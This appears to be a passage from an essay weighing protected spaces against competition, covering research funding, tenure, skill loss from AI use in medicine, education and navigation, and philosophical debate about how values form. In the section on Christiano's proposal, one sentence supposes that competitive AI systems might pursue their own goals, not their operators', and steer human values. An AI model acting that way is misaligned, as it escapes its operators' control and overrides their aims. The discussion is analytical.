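The NIH has a similar scheme, the Director's Pioneer Award, which funds a scientist for five years without requiring a detailed project plan. Nintil reviews an evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006, in which experts rated their work as more important and more innovative than that of similar scientists with ordinary grants. The winners also produced more outstanding papers per scientist, but for the same money, ordinary grants usually led to more citations in total. Selection again complicates the comparison, because even the finalists who missed out had slightly weaker records than the winners before the award.

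About 80% of the unsuccessful applicants still pursued their idea at least in part, using other grants or no funding, and 24% pursued it completely. Some of the exploration in a protected space would have happened without the protection, so crediting the protection with everything the winners discover overstates its effect.

### Professors after tenure

Tenure is a larger natural test because thousands of academics go through the same change. A US university typically employs a new professor on trial for several years, then either grants a permanent post or ends the appointment. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines from five years before tenure to five years after.

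Professors' publication rates climbed steeply before tenure and usually peaked the year before it. They then stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Very few professors stopped publishing, which is some evidence against the fear that people with secure jobs will do nothing. But the sample includes only people who had already met the demanding standard for tenure.

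After tenure, a larger share of their papers was also novel, which Tripodi and colleagues defined as citing combinations of journals that other papers rarely cite together. About two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic in the next five years, while nearly all kept working on an old one. But they produced fewer hits, meaning papers in the most-cited 5% for their subfield and year, and hits also made up a smaller share of their papers.

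The increase in novelty after tenure is small among similar papers. A professor's papers in the same subfield were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel after tenure. Within the same journal, the difference was only 0.7 points. Novelty also rose gradually, with no sharp break at tenure like the one in publication rates, so age or experience could explain the increase. Tripodi and colleagues describe the link as correlational.

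The fall in hits is also hard to interpret. Universities tend to give tenure to people who have recently done well, and people selected after a good run will on average do somewhat worse later, so some decline would appear even if tenure changed nothing. New topics don't seem to explain the decline. Among the roughly 5,000 professors who started one, papers on the new topic became hits more often than their later papers on old topics. This suggests that old lines of research were becoming less productive and that moving on was sensible, at least for the people who managed it.

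HHMI scientists produced more hits and tenured professors fewer, although both groups had gained security. One possible reason is that tenure protects only a salary. As Nintil points out, tenured scientists still need grants to pay for equipment and assistants, so they still depend on the panels that penalise risk. Another is that HHMI investigators faced a serious review later, while tenured professors keep their jobs regardless of their results. The two studies also used different definitions of a hit and different comparisons, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

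HHMI funding and tenure gave researchers security without isolating them. They still read the same journals as everyone else in their field and could copy their colleagues as easily as before.

### Slack in firms

Companies can give people slack, such as spare staff and money, without promising them a job for life. In *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati surveyed 264 departments of two multinational companies and found that those with a moderate amount of slack innovated more than those with very little or a great deal. They argue that slack lets people experiment but also weakens the discipline that ends bad projects. Cause and effect could run the other way, since departments that innovate successfully may find it easier to get extra resources.

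This curve describes spare resources in a department, while the ones for Go players and simulated populations describe the number of players of a game and the number of groups in a population. Because they describe different things, the three curves together don't show that moderation is always best. For example, a department could have the ideal amount of slack while everyone in it copied the same idea.

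### From groups to societies

The closest thing to evidence about whole societies is a historical argument by Derex and colleagues, who suggest that Europe's division into many states may have helped it industrialise first. When one state neglected an invention, another could pursue it, and borders were open enough for ideas to spread later. They present this as one possible influence among many.

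Economists have often read the same history differently, arguing that European states innovated because they had rivals, while a unified China had none to keep up with. Both explanations favour fragmentation, but they differ on whether pressure helped. If rivalry was the main cause of Europe's rise, then fear of falling behind produced discoveries, and shielding states from that fear might have slowed them down. Europe had borders and rivals at the same time, so we cannot separate their effects by studying its history.

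The virus game could separate the effects of connection and pay on a small scale. Researchers would need fully connected and partially connected groups, with some of each kind paid by score and the rest at a flat rate. The flat-rate players could go back and try the other path without losing pay. They could also stop making an effort, as the reader of Alexander's essay expected of a selfish researcher with a job for life.

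## Do unused human skills remain available when needed?

Protected spaces are also supposed to preserve skills, including skills that lead to no discoveries. An engineer who traces a fault by hand repairs the machine and stays able to trace the next fault. The employer sees the repair at once, but the engineer's ability matters only when something changes, such as when the diagnostic software fails or cannot identify a fault.

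The engineer's readiness has option value, but the company needs to pay for it only if engineers would otherwise lose the skill and be unable to regain it in time. Battu's model of adaptive capacity shows what would happen in that case.

### How practice could maintain adaptive capacity

Battu uses three quantities, each between 0 and 1. The intensity of AI use is *a*. Exploration, *s*, is the work people do to diagnose problems, try alternatives and revise their answers. Adaptive capacity is *z*. The first equation links AI use to exploration:

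s = s₀ − αa

Here s₀ is how much people explore without AI, and α is how much exploration AI displaces. Battu illustrates the model with s₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.60, so exploration falls to 0.55 when people use AI at half intensity and to 0.25 at full intensity.

The second equation gives the rate at which capacity changes:

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The first term is growth. People build capacity by exploring, at a rate set by η, and growth slows as they approach the maximum of 1. Growth also depends on existing capacity. With γ = 2, and leaving aside the slowdown near the maximum, people with half as much capacity grow only a quarter as much from the same exploration. According to Battu, this is because people rebuilding a weak skill often lack mentors, working routines and colleagues who remember how things used to be done. The second term is decay, at a rate set by ρ. Capacity decays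 fastest when people do only routine work.

Capacity is steady when growth equals decay. With γ = 2, this happens when

z(1 − z) = ρ(1 − s) / (ηs)

The left side is never more than 0.25, and the right side rises as people explore less. As long as the right side stays below 0.25, two levels of capacity satisfy the equation. The higher one is stable. The lower one is a threshold, and capacity that drops below it keeps falling towards zero. Battu sets η = 4 and ρ = 1, which gives these levels:

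| AI use | Exploration | Stable level of capacity | Collapse threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.583 | Below 0.50 | None above zero | – |

Using AI at half intensity reduces people's capacity by a quarter. Raising the intensity slightly, to 0.583, lowers the stable level of capacity to 0.50, and above that intensity no stable level remains. A manager who judged the danger by the early losses would underestimate it.

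Cutting back on AI may not restore lost skills. Suppose heavy use has reduced capacity to 0.20. If people cut their use to half intensity, capacity keeps falling because it is still below the threshold of 0.29. If they stop using AI, the threshold drops to 0.05 and capacity recovers. Below 0.05, capacity doesn't recover even without AI, and people have to rebuild the skill through apprenticeship or retraining. Recovery is also slow just above the threshold. With no AI use and a capacity of 0.06, capacity initially grows by about 4% per unit of time.

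In Battu's model, a unit of time is how long people who did no exploring would take to lose 63% of their capacity. Under full AI use, capacity falls from 0.95 to 0.05 in about five units. If a unit were two years, an organisation would have about ten years to change its mind. But Battu did not fit the model to data, so a unit might be a month or a decade.

Low capacity does most harm when conditions change. In Battu's version of the rugged landscape, people settle into a routine and have to cross a barrier to reach a better one. How often they cross depends mainly on an exponential term that shrinks as capacity falls. Halving capacity squares this term, so a value of one-tenth becomes one-hundredth. A firm that has lost most of its ability to switch to anything else could therefore still do familiar work well.

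Users also have too little reason to stop in time, because much of the benefit of their capacity goes to other people. In Battu's illustration, society values future capacity about 17 times as much as users do. The best level of AI use for society is about 0.47, where capacity settles near 0.75, while users do best for themselves at full intensity, which destroys their capacity. Even society's best level involves a good deal of AI and some loss of skill, so the externality justifies using less AI than people would choose, but not giving it up.

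The collapse comes from the assumption that γ is greater than 1. With γ = 1 and everything else unchanged, there is no threshold. Full AI use would lower capacity to 0.25, and capacity would recover to about 0.96 once people stopped using AI. Battu gives reasons for the higher value but doesn't measure it.

If the software prompts people to explore more, for instance by asking for their own diagnosis first, α becomes negative and the effect reverses. At α = −0.10, full AI use raises the stable level from 0.95 to 0.99. Battu expects that the same underlying AI could have either effect, depending on how people work with it.

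### Colonoscopy with the software off

The fall in unaided detection at four Polish centres is still the most discussed evidence that professionals lose skill after using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall of 6 percentage points across 1,443 colonoscopies, and the data are consistent with anything between 1.6 and 10.5 points. In the three months after the centres introduced AI, the software was on for some dates and off for others, so the same doctors kept switching between working with and without it.

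The four centres' caseload changed as well as their use of AI. After Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, they used the free capacity to do more diagnostic colonoscopies, 1,382 compared with 795. In the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. But the pause in screening may have freed as much time as the extra patients took. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent looking for growths, which would have helped to settle this.

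In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% they had found without AI in the earlier period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the unaided doctors in those trials had already got worse. But some other change that made adenomas rarer or harder to find could also explain why detection was lower both with and without AI. The fall in unaided detection remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for changes they hadn't recorded.

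Pedersen, Mori and colleagues looked for a similar loss in Norway and did not find one (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
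|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The less experienced doctors had been in the study for almost two years on average by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

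The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the software. Osmani questions whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may instead have changed their habits. The experienced Norwegians got no measurable help from the software, so they had little reason to rely on it.

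A bad habit still matters when doctors are the fallback, because if the software fails, the hospital has to rely on doctors who were using it the day before. The Polish figures would be the better guide to the first few days of an outage, while the Norwegian ones give some hope that the doctors would recover during a longer one.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Here too, unaided detection held steady, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. The study had no similar hospital without AI for comparison, so it is hard to know whether they would have improved more without it.

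One colonoscopy study has found a loss of skill and two have not. The experienced doctors in these studies trained before AI arrived, so we don't yet know what will happen to doctors who never work without it.

### People who are still learning

Someone who never learned a skill can't serve as a fallback either, and will need full training, whereas a lapsed expert might need only a refresher. There is more evidence of harm among learners than among experts, although that evidence is mixed.

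Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months as they took up AI at different times. Using AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by 30%, but scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores in two entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%. The entrance exam declines took about two years to appear in full, as one would expect if the loss grew with each missed bit of practice.

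The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* notes that the students started using AI on their own. Losing interest in school might lead a student both to start copying homework from a chatbot and to do worse in exams, so the drop may overstate the effect of AI.

Randomised trials avoid this problem but tend to be much shorter. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of fraction problems. Some people had an AI assistant that already had the answers, but the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone.

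That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this test by asking for answers. The rule and an attention check removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it. In a second experiment, with 585 people, the researchers based exclusions on a test given before the AI appeared. The gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%.

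The loss in the second experiment was largest among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. A quarter of an hour is also too short for people to forget how to do fractions. The AI users had missed some practice, and some may have lost patience, since their pay didn't depend on right answers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cautions that short experiments do not by themselves establish a lasting loss.

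In other trials, AI helped people build skills that they kept without it. *StudentBench* (2026) compared an hour with an AI tutor to an hour with a human tutor on material from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, and reported equivalent gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test without it. The extra gain was about a quarter of the gain from studying without AI, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Students with access to AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, people learning to stitch kidney wounds with a surgical robot followed an expert's movements on screen. They then beat the control group on six measures in a final test without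 guidance.

In customer support, AI outages come close to testing whether workers can fall back on their own skills. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes a study of 5,172 support agents by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. Agents with two months' experience and an AI assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. According to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), agents kept part of their productivity gains when the system went down, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

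The results seem to depend on whether people still do the thinking themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, in which an ordinary AI tutor raised maths practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave more structured help largely avoided the harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that made people think about how they were using AI. Those who received it did about as well on an unaided test as people who had never had AI.

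In Battu's terms, the design of the software can change α. But efficiency pressure gives people a reason to choose the design that weakens their skills more. For example, an employee whose bonus depends on finished tasks will usually want software that gives the answer. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for more AI help when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone, though this may be because weaker solvers asked more often.

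### Flying by hand

Some professions already try to keep an older skill in use. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights as well as in training. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) brings together evidence on this kind of practice. In one study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a precise approach by hand than total experience or time since flight school. This fits the idea that the skill fades without use, though pilots who fly more often may differ in other ways.

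Hand-flying may not preserve the skills that matter most in an emergency. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, who found that pilots used to automation could still control the aircraft well but had got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Flying by hand on a clear day gives a pilot practice at steering but little at diagnosing failures.

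Airlines can also ignore advice. In 2016, three years after the FAA gave its advice, the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation reported that the FAA lacked any system for making sure pilots could still fly well by hand, and was poorly placed to find out how often they did so. The FAA therefore could not easily tell whether airlines had followed the advice or whether it had worked.

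Binding rules also exist, but they require different kinds of practice. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or do 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Each year, operators also rehearse specified abnormal events and take an operating test. The rehearsals and test come closer to what Casner's results suggest people need, because operators have to recognise a problem and are checked on whether they can. Measuring whether the rules prevent accidents is much harder, because serious reactor emergencies are rare.

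### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation, a fallback for satellite navigation, and later had to rebuild its training. Navigators use it to find a ship's position by measuring the angles of stars with a sextant, but satellite navigation made this look unnecessary. According to Maritime Professional's *USN Cites Modern Threats to (again) Start Teaching Celestial Navigation*, the Navy's university training programme stopped teaching the method in 2000 and the Naval Academy did so in 2006. In TheBlaze's *There was a stir when the Naval Academy stopped teaching this old school concept* (2015), a Navy spokeswoman explains that the fleet also ended its training in 2006 and restored it for ships' navigators in 2011. The Academy brought the subject back in 2015 on the orders of the Chief of Naval Operations, amid worries about the security of GPS.

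By then, few young officers knew how to find their position by the stars. Michigan Public (2016) describes an instructor asking 20 midshipmen who had ever done it. One raised her hand half-heartedly and another wavered. Ocean Navigator reports that the new training gave officers at the Surface Warfare School in Newport 26 hours of classes and sextant practice, while the Academy offered much less.

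The Navy may still need crews who can navigate without GPS. In 2026 the U.S. Department of War said that ships routinely deploy to areas where an enemy could block or fake GPS signals, and that navigators' celestial and paper-chart skills were "already being tested". These deployments are weak evidence that crews have the skills. A record of how quickly and accurately ordinary crews can find their position with GPS switched off would be much better evidence.

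The Academy restarted its celestial navigation course after nearly ten years without it, which is a reason not to pay to keep every old skill in constant use. But the skill had survived elsewhere. ExecutiveGov reports that an instructor, Captain Timothy Tisch, offered the Academy his own teaching materials, and the U.S. Navy describes midshipmen navigating by the stars in a sailing race. A hospital could not count on such help if every other hospital had dropped the skill at the same time. The Navy also had years to retrain its officers, whereas a ship that loses GPS in mid-ocean has to rely on whoever is on board.

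## Do people need freedom from competition to decide what they value?

A navigator's skill can be checked against the ship's actual position, but values have no similar outside check. If ten years of working to exam targets change what a teacher wants from teaching, the teacher will judge the change by their new values and may well approve of it. Because this makes value drift hard to notice, some philosophers and AI safety researchers want people to have room to work out what they care about before the pressure to keep up determines it.

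### How people lose sight of what they wanted

John Stuart Mill (1859) made the classic argument for giving people room to decide what they value. In *On Liberty*, he wanted society to allow "different experiments of living" so that people could find out by trying which ways of life are any good. He thought custom was a poor substitute because the experience behind it may be too narrow or wrongly interpreted, and even a sound custom may not suit an unusual person. Someone who follows a suitable custom merely because it is the custom "gains no practice either in discerning or in desiring what is best".

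Mill thus treats wanting things for oneself as an ability that weakens without use, much as Battu treats adaptive capacity. To separate the ability from what it produces, Mill imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers. The machines do all the work, but Mill thinks exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss, because it also matters what sort of people do the work.

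Mill, though, argued that each person should be free to live by his opinions "at his own cost", not that others should fund him. Someone with rent to pay may be free to try an unusual way of life but unable to afford it. An argument for funding such experiments must also show that other people gain enough from them to justify paying. Mill thinks others can learn from them, but also that only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice.

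Mill's *On Liberty* lists commerce among the causes of growing sameness, since it opens every ambition to "general competition" and makes people of all classes want to rise. But Mill ranks public opinion as a more powerful cause, and a guaranteed income does not protect anyone from public opinion.

Mill's historical evidence is weak. He credits Europe's progress to a "plurality of paths" and says China stood still for thousands of years, which ignores a long record of Chinese inventions. He makes a more useful point at the end of the chapter, where he warns that people who have gone without diversity for a while soon become unable to imagine it. If so, the longer ago a place lost its protected spaces, the less its people will ask for them.

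People can also keep doing an activity while missing its point. In *The Nature of the Virtues*, Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) imagines teaching chess to a bright seven-year-old who has no interest in the game but badly wants candy. The child gets 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. The child may later come to enjoy things that only chess and games like it can provide, such as a particular kind of analytical skill. A child who cheats then loses what makes the game worth playing.

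MacIntyre distinguishes internal goods, which people can get only by taking part in a particular kind of practice, from external goods such as candy, money and prestige, which they can always get in some other way. By a practice he means a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess, farming, physics or portrait painting. A practice has no permanently fixed goal. Painters from Giotto to Rembrandt changed what a portrait could be for as they learned to paint better ones. People therefore discover some of what is worth wanting by taking part, and someone who takes part only for the external rewards may never discover it.

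According to MacIntyre, only people with experience of a practice can judge its internal goods. A hospital manager who has never treated a patient can count appointments but will miss much of what a good doctor is trying to achieve. Yet practices need institutions, as medicine needs hospitals and chess needs clubs. These institutions have to deal in money, power and status to survive, which always threatens to corrupt the practice. A protected space would be an institution too, so it would face the same threat. MacIntyre relies on the people inside to resist this corruption, which requires justice, courage and truthfulness. First Things' *Waiting for St. Vladimir* gives some of MacIntyre's examples of communities that put wealth and power second, including farming and fishing cooperatives.

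But MacIntyre sees a place for competition. He says internal goods come from "competition to excel", and the child in his chess example learns to enjoy the game's competitive intensity. Internal and external goods differ in who gains from them. When Turner transformed seascape painting, everyone who cared about painting benefited, whereas fame for one painter usually leaves less for the others. External rewards can still help, as the candy did when it got the child to start playing chess.

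A score can replace an aim even when nobody offers a reward. In *Value Capture* (2024), C. Thi Nguyen uses the title term for cases where people with rich or still unformed values meet a simpler version of them, often a number, and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own situation. *Value Capture in Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) quotes Nguyen's shorter description, "the simplified version takes over".

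Nguyen's best example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News and World Report*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the ranking, schools had different missions, such as training corporate lawyers or serving poor communities nearby, so applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. The ranking mostly rewarded schools for their entering students' grades and test scores and their graduates' employment rate. Most applicants came to treat the highest-ranked school as simply the best, and most schools gave up their original missions.

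The ranking affected schools and applicants differently. Schools that kept to their own missions fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants, so administrators had to pursue a higher rank whatever they privately valued. Secure funding could relieve that pressure, but it would do less for applicants, most of whom seemed to care about rank for its own sake.

Value capture can happen without a prize. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it warned loudly that it was a gross oversimplification, but governments still became intensely concerned with their position. Shelter from competition would not have helped them, because no concrete reward depended on their rank.

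Nguyen's main objection to value capture is that ready-made values fit people badly. People improve their aims by living with them for a while and noticing whether they feel absorbed or bored. Nguyen took up rock climbing and was miserable trying to advance up the standard difficulty scale, but found the sport restful when looking for elegant climbs and moving with control. A shared score discourages this kind of adjustment because much of its appeal is that everyone uses the same one. Nguyen accepts that value capture is not always wrong. It saves effort, and many people buy a step counter because they want the motivation. A score also avoids this harm if people regularly check that it still serves the purpose they adopted it for.

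### Letting AI compete while people think

Mill, MacIntyre and Nguyen each worry about something narrower than competition, while Paul Christiano worries about competition in general. He divides human activity into deliberation, which includes thinking about what we want, learning from each other and settling disagreements, and competition, which includes making money, campaigning, advertising and fighting wars. In his view, competition pushes people to become whoever can win and spreads the catchiest ideas. He expects it to speed up over the next century as AI systems compete on people's behalf, and fears that people will end up with values they would not have chosen.

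The obvious remedy is for two rivals, Alice and Bob, to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. A fair pause would have to halt both the fighting and any economic development that might put one of them ahead later, which Christiano considers difficult. Some philosophers want humanity to take a "long reflection" before it commits the universe's resources to any particular values. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposed lengths from centuries to a million years and calls the plan "spectacularly bad".

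Christiano proposes instead to separate competing from deciding what to value. Alice and Bob keep competing, but they try to stop the competition from influencing their conclusions. People can already do this to some extent. An entrepreneur can make a fortune first and decide later how to use it, but twenty years of making money will change the entrepreneur and so influence that decision.

AI could remove most of competition's influence on what people value by competing on their behalf. Alice's AI would earn money, keep her safe and shield her from the consequences of the contest while she thought at her own pace. Once she had decided what she wanted, she would tell the AI how to use the influence it had gained for her. Her own efforts would have added almost nothing to the AI's, so she would lose very little by thinking slowly. Most protected spaces reduce output, as when a hospital's mornings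 without AI lead to longer appointments, but nobody gives up any output when deliberation is decoupled from competition.

The plan requires AI that tries to do what its operator wants, which Christiano calls intent alignment. If the most competitive systems pursue their own goals instead, human values will come to follow those goals. The plan also assumes that people who contribute nothing to the competition can keep their claim on its gains, which is more a question of power than of values.

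Christiano thinks competition would still interfere with deliberation even if AI were well behaved, and that the worst problem is persuasion. Alice and Bob have to talk, because other people's arguments and experience improve their conclusions. But every conversation also gives Bob a chance to manipulate Alice by leaving things out or playing on her fears. Each then has a reason to become smarter faster than the other, perhaps by relying on AI they do not fully trust, so they are competing again. They could deliberate separately for a long time, but then they would learn nothing from each other, and either might have turned hostile by the time they met again. They could also agree not to manipulate each other, but Christiano doesn't expect either approach to work cleanly.

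Shifts in the balance of power also cause trouble. Suppose neither Alice nor Bob knows who will come out ahead. An even split of future influence appeals to both, because either might lose. They talk slowly while their AI systems compete at full speed, and before they have settled the details, Alice's side controls nine-tenths of everything. She now has little reason to accept half. They could have made a quick deal at the start, but it might have differed from the one they would have reached with time to think. Christiano suggests a minimal early promise not to look at the result of the contest until they have a better agreement. He admits that this idea is strange, but the problem worries him less than persuasion does.

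A reader of the proposal raised another difficulty that seems at least as serious. In a strange enough situation, Alice may not know what she wants her AI to do, and the AI can't work it out for her. She then has to deliberate in a hurry about the contest, which the arrangement was meant to spare her. Competition tends to produce strange situations because rivals try to surprise each other.

### What competition corrects

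Christiano has doubts about the aim as well as the method. If Alice keeps her resources no matter how badly she thinks, she may never bother to think at all. Bob's community may have such poor habits of argument that it reaches insane conclusions and then devotes vast resources to them. Another person may be so careless that disaster is eventually certain. Ordinarily, all three would lose influence to people who took more care. Decoupling would let them keep it, which Christiano finds scary, though he supports the idea on balance.

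A careful person could imitate the discipline of competition without competing. Alice could look for choices that would make her lose in an open contest and ask whether she still endorses them. A choir would pass this test easily, since the singers know that recordings sound better and want to sing anyway. Bob's community might fail it, because its members would find that they lose arguments with outsiders for no reason they can defend. But the people who most need this test are the least likely to try it, and Christiano suspects that most of us fall short.

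Wei Dai, who has discussed these questions with Christiano for years, is more pessimistic and asks whether deliberation got as far as it did only because of competition. On this account, modern habits of reasoning came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without the right kind of pressure, standards of reasoning might drift. People hold beliefs partly to signal which group they belong to, so beliefs can change the way fashions do. New media can also unintentionally destroy old habits of argument.

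The two put rough numbers on their disagreement. Christiano guessed that humanity would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through harder ones. Competitive discipline might halve the first loss but would do little about the second. If so, it would save about 5% of the future's potential value, which is a lot, but competition could easily do more damage than that. Dai guessed that humanity would lose well over half of the potential value through failures of deliberation, but didn't estimate how much of that loss competition would prevent.

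Neither Dai nor Christiano had much evidence. Dai pointed to local policy debates in which people weighed arguments by the speaker's race or sex, and to intelligent friends who became certain that Donald Trump's opponents had stolen an election. Christiano saw little sign that such lapses become permanent, and Dai agreed that nobody can observe the far future. These examples also come from a country where politicians, broadcasters and social media companies compete fiercely for attention, so competition as such did not prevent the decline. Dai could answer that only certain kinds of competition help. That is plausible, but conquest is an odd kind to rely on because it spreads whatever helps states win wars, and a society can be very good at reasoning about artillery without being good at working out what it wants.

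### Did competition give people their values?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge goes further than Dai. Millidge argued in a talk at a San Diego workshop in December 2025 that kindness, love and fairness themselves come from competition. People who cooperate can beat people who fight each other, so evolution favoured affection between allies and anger at those who break the social contract. Cultures then turned these drives into ideals such as duty and justice, which help large societies hold together. Millidge thinks slack leads to drift instead. Most ways of moving away from a good solution are bad, so people under no pressure tend to end up with "really strange things" that they do not even value. Scott Alexander's animals needed slack to cross a valley, but Millidge expects most animals in that position to get lost.

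Millidge adds that competition produces cooperative values only when the competitors have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must also have something to gain from each other, meet repeatedly, and remember how others behaved.

A small example shows how much depends on repeated dealings. Two traders each gain 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the victim gains nothing. Traders who will never meet again do better by cheating, whatever the other does. Now suppose that after each deal there is a probability *p* that they meet again, and that a victim never deals honestly with the same cheat afterwards. Against an honest partner, the expected totals are:

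honesty: 3 / (1 − p)

cheating: 5 + p / (1 − p)

An honest trader does at least as well as a cheat when *p*, the chance of meeting again, is at least one half. At 0.9, an honest trader can expect 30 in total and a cheat 14. At 0.2, the honest trader can expect 3.75 and the cheat 5.25. This difference comes only from the chance of meeting again, since the traders are equally selfish and compete equally hard in both cases.

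Several readers replied that traders like these are not friends. In the comments on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the LessWrong version of the talk, one argued that people who cooperate only because it benefits them will betray their allies as soon as it stops doing so, and that real friendship means caring about the friend. Another compared societies of cooperating machines to corporations, which also have reputations and keep agreements. This commenter thought that was useful, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

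The commenter who replied most directly agreed that slack does not reliably produce good values, but said that competition does no better. The commenter thought that no natural force systematically produces goodness: "No such force exists. Too bad." Millidge mostly agreed. He said that competition can produce goodness, and did so in human evolution, but that this depends on the circumstances, and that future cooperation need not include humans. Someone else pointed out that people developed these values towards others of similar power, and have treated other animals much worse.

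This exchange leaves little support for the idea that competition protects people's values. Even if competition created their present values, more of it may not preserve them, because conditions may have changed. Slack and competition can both cause value drift that nobody chose. Slack lets values drift in any direction, while competition moves them towards whatever wins. Millidge is right, though, that leaving people alone is not enough. They also need some way to notice when they are going wrong.

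### Which competition to keep

Mill, MacIntyre and Nguyen each describe a way for people to test what they value. Mill wanted people to prove the worth of different lives in practice, where others could see the results. In MacIntyre's account, beginners have to accept the judgement of better practitioners before they can improve. Nguyen's climber pays attention to boredom and dread. People can learn something unwelcome from each of these checks, and none requires anyone to go out of business. The arguments from values therefore support shelter from scores that people can't adjust and from rewards that have little to do with the activity, but not full shelter, in which nothing ever counts against an idea.

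Christiano reaches a similar conclusion. He hopes to keep some of the discipline of competition by allowing only safe kinds. For example, states could compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. If people were free to leave, a state that did badly would lose residents to its neighbours. Its leaders would then have a reason to reconsider, and its people would survive the mistake.

One way to judge whether a contest is safe is to look at what happens to the loser. A chess player who loses can play again tomorrow and may have learned something. A law school that fell in the rankings lost the donations and students it needed to pursue its mission. A conquered state may lose everything. A chess player can therefore hold unpopular values with little risk, while a law school that does so puts its mission at risk and a state may not survive. By this standard, a funder could let laboratories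 or schools compete for prestige and extra money while guaranteeing the budget they need to carry on.

Experiments give a little support to the fear that competition makes people behave worse. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested this with 45 experimental designs because earlier results had been inconclusive. In the pooled data, competition had a small harmful effect on moral behaviour, but the effect varied between designs by substantially more than sampling error could explain. That variation is roughly what one would expect if the rules of a contest matter more than competing itself, though it could also come from differences in how the designs measured morality.

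Safe competition is still open to value capture. If states competed to be good places to live, someone would publish a ranking, and the Human Development Index suggests that governments would soon be working to improve their position in it. It would be safer to have several rankings that disagree, or to let people visit and judge for themselves, as law school applicants used to do. The danger is probably greatest for people who are still forming their values, because they have fewer settled values to check a score against, and this is a reason to keep rankings away from schoolchildren for longer than from surgeons.

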